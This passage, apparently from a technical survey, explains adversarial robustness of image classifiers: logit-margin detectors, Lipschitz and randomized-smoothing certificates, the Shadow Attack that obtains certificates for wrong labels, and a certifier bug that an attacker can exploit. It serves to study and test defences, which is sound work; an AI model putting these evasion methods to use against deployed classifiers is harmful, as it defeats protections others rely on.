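| 10 on CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.956 to 0.990 | 6% to 22% |
| 5 on ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.910 to 0.963 | 25% to 36% |

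In the last column, a false positive is a robust picture that the detector flags. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 pictures are fragile. At 95% detection, the detector flags 3,800 of them and accepts the other 200. With a false positive rate of 20%, it also flags 1,200 of the 6,000 robust pictures, so it accepts 5,000 pictures, 4% of which are fragile. With a false positive rate of 83%, it accepts only about 1,200 pictures, 16% of which are fragile.

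At 95% detection, the false positive rate for Xu and colleagues' network is as bad as for Ding and colleagues' network, even though its AUROC is higher (0.833 compared with 0.675). Some of the fragile pictures for Xu and colleagues' network must have high logit margins, so detecting 95% of them requires a very high threshold.

Margin consistency had little to do with how robust a network was overall. Xu and colleagues' network kept 63.9% accuracy under attack, more than most of the others, while a small network with standard adversarial training kept 36.9% and had a correlation of 0.75. Both exceptions came from training methods designed to enlarge the input margin directly, which may be part of the explanation but is probably not all of it. Ding and colleagues' network for the L2 norm had a correlation of 0.66, the lowest of the ten L2 networks but far above 0.28.

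Where the correlation is strong, the logit margin can also save computation. An evaluator can attack a few hundred images, find the logit margin threshold that best separates the fragile ones from the rest, and use it to estimate accuracy under attack for the whole test set. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below two percentage points for most networks.

### Why the two margins might agree

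A classifier of this kind uses a *feature extractor* to turn the picture into a list of numbers, then a linear layer to compute the logits from that list. In feature space, the boundary between two classes is flat, and the distance from the picture's features to that boundary is exactly the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors.

If these weight differences are about the same size for every pair of classes, the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the nearest boundary in feature space. When Ngnawé and colleagues used the exact distance instead, the correlation on the CIFAR networks changed by at most 0.04, with the weakest rising from 0.28 to 0.32. The two exceptions must therefore be inconsistent because of how the feature extractor maps distances between pictures to distances between features, not because of the linear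 layer.

They hypothesize that the feature extractor in a margin-consistent network behaves locally like an *isometry* (a map that preserves distances), up to a constant factor. This has to hold only in the direction of the nearest boundary, but the factor must be the same for every picture. If the extractor stretches distances by a factor of 50, a picture 0.02 from the boundary is 1 from it in feature space, and a picture 0.04 away is 2 from it. If the factor for the second picture were only 20, its distance would be 0.8, and the order would reverse.

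To support this, they measured the distance between each picture's features and those of its nearest adversarial example. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. The hypothesis predicts this, but a correlation is a much weaker relationship than a constant factor. The measurements also cover only the shortest route from a natural picture to a boundary, while an attacker can look for a direction in which the stretch is unusually large.

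They warn that continuing to train long after the network fits its training data perfectly could destroy margin consistency, because the features of each class tend to collapse onto a single point. A fully collapsed network would give fragile and robust images of a class the same features, so their logit margins would also be the same. In practice the collapse is incomplete, and the detector can use the small differences that remain.

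### Learning a better score

For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network with five layers of 512 units to predict the input margin from the features. They used its output, the *pseudo-margin*, in place of the logit margin. To get training data, they estimated the input margins of 5,000 training pictures by attacking them. They kept 1,000 for validation and trained the network to minimize the squared error on the rest.

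| Network | Score | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83% |
| Ding and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.885 | 51% |
| Xu and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.937 | 33% |

So the features of both networks contain information about fragility that the logit margin doesn't capture. But the pseudo-margin comes from a second neural network trained only on natural images, much like the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017. An attacker who knows this second network's weights can follow its gradient to raise the pseudo-margin.

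### The attacked pictures in the appendix

An appendix to the paper compares the detector's thresholds with the logit margins of adversarial examples. For each network, it gives the 99th percentile of those margins and the threshold that catches 95% of fragile natural pictures at 8/255. The percentiles range from 0.01 to 1.64 and the thresholds from 1.20 to 11.04, and for every network listed the threshold is higher. These are five of the CIFAR-10 networks:

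| Network | Accuracy under attack | 99th percentile, adversarial examples | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 67.7% | 1.32 | 2.02 |
| Wang and colleagues | 67.3% | 0.70 | 2.14 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | 57.3% | 1.64 | 3.01 |
| Addepalli and colleagues (2021) | 51.1% | 0.01 | 1.20 |
| Madry and colleagues' method | 36.9% | 0.06 | 11.04 |

The adversarial examples are the ones FAB produced to estimate the input margins, so they lie just past the decision boundary, where logit margins are small in any network. The comparison would have given similar results even if the detector were useless against an attacker who moves the examples further past the boundary.

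Some of these margins are high, which is more surprising. On Cui and colleagues' network, the most robust one tested, 1% of the examples had margins above 1.32, about two-thirds of the threshold, although the attack was designed to find the boundary. The attack may have overshot in places where the logits change steeply. If so, an attack designed to raise the margin might not need a much larger perturbation on those pictures. The appendix leaves out the two weakly consistent networks, where a high-margin attack seems most likely to succeed.

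Ngnawé and colleagues claim only that the detector would flag these specific examples, and leave specially crafted inputs to future research.

### What margin consistency would imply for an attack

Suppose x is a picture that the network labels a cat. An attacker adds a change δ, no larger than ε, and the network labels the result, x′, a dog.

1. Subtracting δ from x′ gives x again, which the network labels a cat.
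2. So a change no larger than ε is enough to flip the label of x′, and its input margin is at most ε.
3. By the definition used for natural pictures, x′ is therefore fragile at budget ε.
4. If the network is margin-consistent on a set of inputs that includes x′, the theorem guarantees a threshold that flags exactly the fragile inputs in that set. That threshold flags x′.

The argument holds for any attack, however high the wrong class's margin. An attacked image may keep its wrong label under changes much smaller than the attacker's, but not under every change of the same size, because reversing the attack restores the original image and its correct label. A perfectly margin-consistent network with the right threshold would therefore detect every successful attack within the budget.

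An attacked picture with too high a logit margin is therefore evidence against margin consistency on crafted inputs. Suppose x′ has a logit margin of 5, and a natural picture of a truck has a logit margin of 4 and an input margin of 10/255. At a budget of 8/255, x′ has the smaller input margin but the larger logit margin, so the pair is a counterexample of the kind used in the proof.

The comparison with a robust picture matters because getting past the detector doesn't by itself prove inconsistency. A defender chooses the threshold using natural pictures, and the most robust of the fragile ones might have an input margin of 7/255. An attacked picture with an input margin of 7.5/255 could have a slightly higher logit margin and get through without any pair being out of order. The threshold that Ngnawé and colleagues use also lets 5% of fragile natural pictures through by design, so an occasional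 attack that gets through would show nothing new.

The argument also holds only if the attacker stays within the perturbation budget the defender assumed. If the defender sets the threshold for 8/255 and the attacker can change pixels by 16/255, x′ may have an input margin of 12/255. A perfect detector would then correctly accept x′ as robust at 8/255, even though the model misclassifies it.

A defender who used the detector this way would lose many natural pictures, because flagging a fragile picture that nobody has attacked is a false alarm. Cui and colleagues' network classifies 92.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 67.7% under attack, so between 24% and 32% of the pictures are fragile, depending on how many of the unaltered pictures it misclassifies are also fragile. On this network, the most robust in the study, the detector's threshold flags 95% of fragile pictures and 18% of robust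 ones, or between 37% and 43% of all unaltered pictures.

### How steep the network must be

In a simple geometric model, an attacker can get past the threshold only if the logit margin grows faster beyond the decision boundary than it does for typical natural pictures. Suppose the logit margin of typical natural pictures is 100 times their input margin, so the threshold for 8/255 is 3.14. With a cat picture whose input margin is 2/255, the attacker uses a quarter of the budget to reach the boundary with dog and can go at most 6/255 beyond it in a straight line. If the slope on the dog side is also 100, the dog's logit margin ends at 2.35 and the detector flags the picture. If the slope is 150, the margin ends at 3.53 and the detector accepts it.

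In this model, the slope beyond the boundary has to exceed the typical slope by a factor of ε / (ε − r), where r is the input margin of the original picture:

| Input margin of the original | Budget left after the boundary | Slope needed, relative to typical |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 7/255 | 1.14 |
| 2/255 | 6/255 | 1.33 |
| 4/255 | 4/255 | 2 |
| 6/255 | 2/255 | 4 |
| 7/255 | 1/255 | 8 |

The attacker therefore has the best chance with images that were already close to a boundary. Slopes must vary between natural images, or the two rankings would agree perfectly. The steepest directions are the ones that matter to an attacker, but the correlations don't measure how much steeper they are than typical ones.

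### Does adversarial training keep wrong margins low?

There is good reason to expect adversarial training to help, because it trains the network on attacked images, usually with cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a wrong class wins by a logit margin of m, the loss is at least ln(1 + e^m), which is 0.69 for m = 0, 3.05 for m = 3 and about 10 for m = 10. Training therefore directly discourages high-margin mistakes, at least on the training images and for the attacks used in training.

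The side effects of adversarial training are harder to interpret. Grabinski, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, analysed a range of adversarially trained networks and found them significantly less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on clean pictures. Lower confidence would protect a system that used a fixed threshold such as 99%, but the threshold for fragility comes from each network's own margins. If a developer halved every logit, the attacker's margins and the threshold would both halve, and the detector would make the same decisions. The wrong class's margin has to be low relative to the margins of robust natural pictures.

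In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence about what an attacker can do to a robust network. They used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet or on a version of it with fewer classes. Starting from one picture, they searched for a change that made its *representation*, the list of numbers that the linear layer takes as input, as close as possible to that of a second, unrelated picture.

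With ordinary networks, the search succeeded with almost no visible change to the first picture. With networks adversarially trained in the L2 norm, the result looked like the second picture. When the size of the change was limited, a robust network's representation stayed far from its target until the limit was much larger than the budget used in training. Even under a tight limit, some recognizable features of the target appeared in the picture.

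The logits are a linear function of the representation, so an attacker who copied a natural picture's representation would also copy all its logits, but on robust networks an attacker can't do this at small budgets. This partly supports the expectation of Tramèr and colleagues that logit matching would probably fail on such a network. The support is only partial because an attacker can match the logits without matching the whole representation. A ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 numbers, and for ten classes they feed into only ten logits.

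Getting past a minimum-margin detector is easier still, because the attacker only needs one wrong class to lead the others by enough and doesn't have to imitate a particular picture. In feature space, that means moving far enough across one flat boundary. Suppose the target representation is 30 units away and a suitable boundary is 2 units away. An attacker who can move the features by 5 units can't come close to matching the target, but could finish 3 units beyond the boundary. Engstrom and colleagues' result shows that robust networks restrict how far features can move, but not that they restrict it enough to keep an attacker from getting past this detector.

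Older results show that adversarially trained models can still make confident mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier had an average confidence of 81.4% on the examples it still misclassified. For ten classes, that confidence corresponds to a logit margin of between 1.5 and 3.7, which overlaps with the thresholds in Ngnawé and colleagues' appendix. But Goodfellow and colleagues trained with a single-step attack on a different dataset, so the numbers can't be compared directly. Kaya and colleagues more recently attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but their results don't show how many of the wrong labels had high margins.

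*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports the closest recent experiment. It tests two detectors that set the required logit margin according to how steeply the network's output changes near each input. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 0.5, they caught every attack but also flagged about 93% of clean images, so that detection rate means little. On a network adversarially trained with the same budget, one detector caught 99.6% of attacks and flagged 32% of clean images, and the other caught 98.4% and flagged 30%.

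Those attacks were ordinary PGD. The paper uses its attack that searches for the largest wrong-class margin in a separate test, for which it names no adversarially trained network. Both tests gave encouraging results, but an attacker who raises the margin on a robust network could still do better than either result suggests.

### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a high-margin attack on the detector that Ngnawé and colleagues proposed. Later work has used margin consistency for other purposes. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it to train networks that classify lung tissue. They give slides with low logit margins more weight in training, to make the network less sensitive to variations in staining, blur and folds in the tissue. They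 report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation for the agreement between features and logits. This differs from the correlation between input and logit margins measured on CIFAR-10, but the drop shows that such agreement can weaken on new data even without an attack.

A direct test would need little that researchers don't already have:

1. Take networks from the original study, including the two exceptions. On half of the test pictures, set the threshold that catches 95% of fragile pictures at 8/255.
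2. For each correctly classified picture in the other half, run a separate attack towards every wrong class. Maximize that class's logit minus the highest other logit, within 8/255, and use the whole budget instead of stopping when the label changes.
3. Keep the attacked picture with the highest wrong-class margin, and record whether it passes the threshold.
4. Repeat with smaller and larger budgets, without changing the threshold.

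The main result would be the share of all correctly classified pictures for which the attacker gets a wrong label past the detector. On Cui and colleagues' network, at most about 27% could be at risk at 8/255, because the rest resist the known attacks. If half of these vulnerable pictures passed the detector once attacked, the attacker would succeed on about 13% of all correctly classified pictures. If only about 5% of them passed, the detector would be treating attacked pictures much as it treats fragile natural ones.

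The attack should use the logits rather than the softmax probabilities, since a loss based on probabilities can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows this for text classifiers. Rescaling a network's logits made it extremely confident or extremely unsure without changing any of its predictions. Standard attacks then succeeded less often because the rescaling disrupted their search, although the network was no more robust. A simple check is to multiply all the logits and the threshold by ten and run the attack again. The share of images that pass should stay the same.

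Evaluators could also plant examples with high wrong-class margins, as in the binarization test of Zimmermann and colleagues, and confirm that the attack finds them. Without this check, a low pass rate could simply be the result of a weak attack.

The attacked pictures would also let an evaluator check the input margins, by running FAB on each one to estimate its distance from the nearest change of class. The true distance is at most 8/255, because undoing the attack restores the original label. If FAB returns 12/255, its estimate is too high, and a high logit margin might have contributed to the error. For each attacked picture, the smaller of FAB's estimate and the size of the attacker's change is an upper bound on the true distance. The evaluator could then use these bounds to look for robust natural pictures with lower logit margins than attacked ones, which would be counterexamples to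 margin consistency.

Testing the pseudo-margin would require a different attack, because the pseudo-margin can be high when the logit margin is low. The attacker would need to produce a wrong label and a high pseudo-margin at once. The selective and orthogonal attacks of Bryniarski and colleagues address this problem. The pseudo-margin network ends in a sigmoid, which flattens at both ends much as the softmax does, so the attack should raise the sigmoid's input rather than its output.

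## Certificates computed from the margin, and attacks that obtain them

Margin consistency may fail on pictures an attacker constructs, but a proven limit on how fast a network's logits can change holds for every input. Given such a limit, a large enough margin proves that no small change to the input can alter the predicted class.

### From a limit on steepness to a certificate

Let f(x) be the full list of logits for a picture x. The *Lipschitz constant* of f is the smallest number L such that, for any two pictures x and x′,

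‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. If L is 10, a change of length 0.5 to the picture moves the list of logits by at most 5.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this limit to turn a margin into a certificate. Suppose a network labels x a cat with margin m, and an attacker adds a change of length at most ε to x.

1. The list of logits moves by at most Lε.
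2. For another class, say dog, to overtake cat, the gap between their logits must shrink by at least m.
3. The most efficient way to shrink the gap is to lower the cat logit by some amount a, raise the dog logit by the same a, and leave the rest alone. This closes the gap by 2a, and the move has length √2 × a.
4. A move of length Lε therefore closes the gap by at most √2·L·ε. If m is larger than that, no class can overtake cat.

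With L = 10 and ε = 0.5, the margin has to exceed 7.07. The rule also gives each picture a certified radius of m / (√2·L), so with a margin of 10, no change shorter than 0.707 can alter the predicted class. Kalita and Singh point out that the factor √2 is the best possible in general, because the equal and opposite move in step 3 can occur.

### The same limit on the attacker

The inequality also limits how far an attacker can push a wrong class. As in the linear example, the original margin and the wrong class's margin can't add up to more than the largest possible shift, which is 7.07 here. If the cat's margin on the original picture is 2, the dog's margin on the attacked picture is at most 5.07. In general,

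wrong-class margin at x′ ≤ √2·L·ε − clean margin at x

This holds for any loss and any number of steps, so a Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 6 would fail on this picture within the budget.

A detector that accepts only margins above 7.07 therefore rejects every picture that an attacker has moved from a correct label to a wrong one within the budget. It also rejects the unaltered cat picture. The detector can't use the lower limit of 5.07 because that limit depends on the clean margin, and the detector receives only the attacked picture.

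*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) builds the rule into the classifier as an extra output that is chosen whenever the margin is too small. It also proves that half the threshold is enough to guarantee that no two accepted pictures within 0.5 of each other have different labels. If the detector accepts only margins above 3.54, the margins of two such pictures would add up to more than 7.07, which is the most the bound allows. An attacker therefore can't turn an accepted cat into an accepted dog. But the attacker can still start from a cat that the detector would have rejected, such as the one with a margin of 2. The bound then allows the dog a margin of up to 5.07, which is above the threshold.

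### Why ordinary networks rarely benefit

A defender needs L or an upper bound on it. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so defenders usually multiply the constants of the layers to get an upper bound. If each of ten layers can stretch a difference by at most a factor of 2, this bound is 1,024. The true constant may be far smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most.

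Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose their bound was on a small network with ordinary training. Their upper bound on the slope was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. Even with a slightly tighter version of the certificate, which treats the last layer separately, the median certified radius was only 0.012, enough to cover changing nine pixel values by one brightness step each. The median change that an attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times as large.

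A better estimate of L would not help a network that really is steep. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) plots the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 picture. The margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The average slope is therefore about 146, and √2·L must be at least that large for this network. A threshold that ruled out every attack at ε = 0.5 would then have to be at least 73, about seven times the picture's own margin.

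Attention layers in transformers are an even harder case, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks. Kalita and Singh avoid needing the Lipschitz constant L by estimating a threshold from measured logit changes, but their guarantee covers only a fixed set of mild image operations.

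### Networks with a known constant

Developers can instead build a network whose constant is known in advance, usually 1. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects vectors, so its constant is exactly 1. Common activation functions such as ReLU never enlarge the difference between two inputs, so a network that stacks orthogonal layers and these activations has a constant of at most 1.

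Brau and colleagues sort the methods by how they keep the weights within this limit. Some add a penalty to the training loss, which brings the matrices close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee the limit. Others compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula that produces only matrices within the limit. A newer group of methods changes the training step so that the weight matrices always stay orthogonal.

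Fixing L at 1 has no drawback in itself, since dividing all the logits by L divides every margin by the same number. But it is hard to get large margins from a network whose outputs can't change quickly. Tsuzuku and colleagues' training method adds √2·c·L to every wrong class's logit, so the loss is low only when the margin exceeds that amount. On their small network, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02.

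The method reduces accuracy on clean pictures. On a larger network for photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, while accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack of length 0.5 rose from 21.0% to 55.1%. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if c is extremely large, the best solution is a network that gives every picture the same logits, which is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

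*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best results so far. The table compares its largest networks with BRONet, from 2025. *Certified accuracy* is the share of all test pictures that the network labels correctly and with a certificate for the stated radius.

| Dataset | Radius | BRONet, clean | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, clean | LipNeXt, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
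| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 87.2% | 54.5% | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 61.6% | 49.1% | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 61.6% | 27.2% | 63.6% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | not given | not given | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Most of the improvement is in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at the larger radius rose by 1.3 percentage points, with a network more than seven times the size. The ImageNet results are harder to compare, because only BRONet trained on extra computer-generated images and LipNeXt had far more parameters (2 billion, against 86 million). The two LipNeXt rows for ImageNet come from separately trained networks. Before LipNeXt, the best certified accuracy that Hu and colleagues list for a Lipschitz network at a radius of 1 was 14.2%.

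These radii are Euclidean lengths and much smaller than they look. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about two-thirds of a brightness step. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, the usual maximum-norm limit, can make a change about 12 times as long.

A detector that accepts only pictures with a certificate for 36/255 would accept 72% of the ImageNet pictures that LipNeXt labels correctly. It would accept between 41.2% and 84.2% of all the pictures. The exact share is unclear because certified accuracy leaves out wrong predictions that have a certificate. If every wrong prediction had one, only 49% of the accepted labels would be right. The true figure is probably much higher, since mistakes on natural pictures tend to have low margins. Some of the rejected pictures may also be robust, because certified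 accuracy is only a lower limit on true robust accuracy. Accuracy under known attacks is an upper limit.

### Certificates from a vote

*Randomized smoothing* gives certificates for a network whose own constant is unknown. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the picture, runs the network on each, and takes a vote. If the leading class has a share p of the votes and the runner-up a share q, the certified radius is

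(σ / 2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q))

where Ψ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 99% and 1%, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

Brau and colleagues explain that this certificate is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Averaging over noise smooths the network, so each converted vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the picture. According to Hu and colleagues, certifying a picture takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, and the rate of false certificates is usually below 0.1%.

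### The Shadow Attack

An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change the label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, therefore let the change grow longer than the radius and control how it looks instead. For a chosen wrong class, their *Shadow Attack* looks for the change δ that minimizes

spoofing loss + λ₁ × C(δ) + λ₂ × TV(δ) + λ₃ × Dissim(δ)

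The spoofing loss is low when the classifier gives the wrong label with a strong certificate. The other terms keep the change inconspicuous:

- C measures the average size of the change in each colour channel, which prevents large shifts in overall colour or brightness.
- TV, the total variation, adds up differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, so that the change is smooth.
- Dissim measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ, so that the attack mostly lightens or darkens pixels without changing their hue.

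A change can satisfy all three terms and still have a large Euclidean length. For example, a change of 0.05 (about 13 brightness steps) to every value in a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 2.8. If neighbouring pixels change together, the result may just look like different lighting. Ghiasi and colleagues claim that the changes look natural, but they support this with example pictures rather than a test on viewers.

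Against randomized smoothing, the spoofing loss is the cross-entropy for a wrong class, averaged over 400 noisy copies of the picture, so the attack tries to get every copy classified as that class. The attacker repeats the search for every wrong class and keeps the best result. An attack that could change the three colour channels separately always found an adversarial example for pictures on which the classifier had not abstained. A version limited to grey changes succeeded 98.5% of the time.

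These are the mean certified radii:

| Dataset | σ | Natural pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, attacked images with wrong labels had larger certified radii than natural images at every noise level, so a detector that required a minimum radius would tend to accept attacked images more often than natural ones. Smoothed classifiers with adversarial training did little better, with radii of 0.60 for natural images and 0.65 for attacked ones at σ = 0.50.

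Ghiasi and colleagues say the attacked pictures have larger radii on average throughout, but their own ImageNet figures show this only at the lowest noise level, and barely. At the other two levels, requiring a minimum radius would have stopped many attacks. This may be partly because they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes on ImageNet to save time.

They also attacked CROWN-IBP, a certified defence against maximum-norm changes. The defence calculates the range of values each pixel could take within the budget, carries these ranges through the network layer by layer, and issues a certificate if no combination of values within them could change the label. The attack included this calculation in its spoofing loss. The table gives averages over several CIFAR-10 networks, restated here as success rates.

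| Certified budget | Networks | Natural pictures with a correct, certified label | Attacked pictures with a wrong, certified label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.8% | 32.7% |

On average, these networks certified the attacker's wrong labels more often than correct labels on natural images. The success rate in the paper's text for 2/255, only about 15%, doesn't match its table. When Ghiasi and colleagues aimed only for a wrong label, the attack failed about 50% more often by this measure, so a confident mistake doesn't automatically receive a strong certificate.

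### What the attack refutes

Every certificate that the attack obtained can be true. A certified radius of 0.65 around an attacked picture means that every picture within 0.65 of it gets the same wrong label. The original picture gets a different label, so the attacker must have changed it by more than 0.65. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't invalidate the certificate.

The attack shows that a prediction can be certified even when its label is wrong and the image has been tampered with. Brau and colleagues likewise define a certificate as a guarantee that a prediction is stable, whether or not it is correct. Certifying correctness would require the true label, which is not available when the classifier makes its prediction.

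The bound on wrong-class margins also still holds, but it grows with the size of the change the attacker is allowed to make. In the example with L = 10 and a clean margin of 2, a change of length 2 raises the limit on the wrong class's margin from 5.07 to 26.3, far above the detector's threshold of 7.07. Ghiasi and colleagues did not attack networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant, but those networks have the same limitation. With L = 1, a clean margin of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, the theorem protects the picture only against changes shorter than about 0.5, or 2.3 brightness steps per value on CIFAR-10. A real attack might need a much longer change, but the certificate does not establish that.

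*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification, arguing that resistance to small, bounded changes is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. It adds that a proof ends the cycle in which each new defence falls to a new attack. Both claims are compatible with the Shadow Attack, which makes changes larger than the certified bound and so does not contradict the proof. A minimal requirement can still be far from sufficient, and *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) warns that users may take the word "guaranteed" to mean more security than a certificate provides.

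An attacker searching for an adversarial example can use a certified radius to work out how far to jump without skipping over a nearer one. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that exploits certificates. The attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

### Faults in the certifier

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but the program that issues certificates has bugs and rounding errors. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that the code released with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* certified any picture whose logits were all equal, even though such a picture has a margin of zero and should not be certified. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by using gradient descent to push the logits towards zero,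 and the program would then certify it for any radius. Tobler et al. wrote a replacement with a machine-checked proof that it is correct.

A subtler fault is in how programs estimate a layer's constant. The standard method approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and every certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the true value from above.

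Rounding can make a certificate wrong even when its formula is correct. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search for adversarial examples just inside the certified radius, where none should exist. When the attacker could also exploit rounding in how the change's length was measured, the search succeeded on more than half of the random linear classifiers tested and on 15% of attempts against a network for handwritten digits. When the length was measured exactly, the search still sometimes succeeded, but less often. LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic in training to save computation, and Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of its constant therefore depends on rounding throughout the process.

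## Models trained to give attacked inputs low confidence

A certificate covers changes only up to a stated distance, and a wrong answer with a high margin can lie just beyond it. A defender could instead train the network to give lower confidence as a picture moves away from natural ones. According to *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024), confidence must be low everywhere around natural pictures, so that no adversarial example with high confidence exists. Rejecting low-confidence inputs would then work even against an attacker who knows the rule.

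### Changing the training target

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) changes ordinary adversarial training in two ways, one of which is the attack used in training. The attack raises the highest probability among the wrong classes instead of lowering the true class's probability, because a wrong answer must be confident to get past a confidence threshold.

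The second change is to the answer the network learns to give. Ordinary adversarial training demands full probability for the true class, however much the attacker has changed the picture. The new target moves from the true label towards equal probabilities for all K classes as the change δ grows:

target = λ × (true label) + (1 − λ) × (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞ / ε)^ρ

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, ε is the training budget, and ρ sets how fast the target flattens. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10, which gives these targets for ten classes:

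| Share of budget used | λ | Target for true class | Target for each other class | Implied logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | unlimited |
| 5% | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.040 | 2.77 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 | 1.85 |
| 25% | 0.056 | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

Half of each training batch consists of attacked pictures and the other half of clean ones. The loss is

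(cross-entropy with the mixed target, summed over attacked pictures) + (cross-entropy with the true label, summed over clean pictures)

With a mixed target, the cross-entropy is the average of the classes' negative log probabilities, weighted by each class's share of the target. For a picture at the edge of the budget, the loss is lowest, at 2.30, when all ten probabilities are equal. If the network gives one class 0.9 and divides the rest evenly, the loss is 4.06, whether that class is right or wrong. The method therefore penalizes confident correct answers on heavily attacked pictures as much as confident mistakes.

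### Why low confidence might spread

Ordinary adversarial training doesn't constrain a network's predictions on images outside the perturbation budget, and Stutz and colleagues note that adversarial examples often lie just beyond it. They suspect the cause is that the training demands high confidence on attacked images. A network can't keep predicting "cat" with high confidence in every direction from a picture of a cat, because some directions lead to pictures of dogs. Low confidence doesn't create this conflict, so it is easier to extend to larger changes, or to changes measured in another norm.

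The steep drop in the target may help. With ρ = 10, the target is almost uniform across classes over the outer half of the budget, so training does not reward the network for becoming confident again further out. When Stutz and colleagues gradually blended a handwritten 2 into a 7, their network's confidence soon fell and stayed low for most of the way, while that of an ordinary adversarially trained network stayed high throughout. This fits their explanation, but an attacker searches for exceptions, and a straight line between two digits is unlikely to hit one.

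They also prove that the method can avoid a loss of accuracy caused by ordinary adversarial training. Suppose a task has only two pictures, exactly ε apart, with different labels, and one of them makes up 30% of the data. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker can turn each picture into the other, so the network is trained to give both labels to the same picture. It does best by always giving the more common label, which is wrong 30% of the time. With the new target, the network is trained to give both labels equal probability on attacked pictures, so the clean pictures determine which label it favors, and it gets both right.

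### Error after rejection

A network that can reject pictures needs a different measure of error. Stutz and colleagues first set the confidence threshold, using only clean pictures, so that it rejects at most 1% of those the network classifies correctly. They call this a 99% true positive rate because they count accepted clean pictures as positives. For their network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the threshold was about 0.6. With ten classes, a confidence of 0.6 corresponds to a logit margin between 0.4 and 2.6.

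The *error after rejection* is then

(pictures with at least one accepted, wrongly labelled version within the budget) / (pictures with at least one accepted version within the budget)

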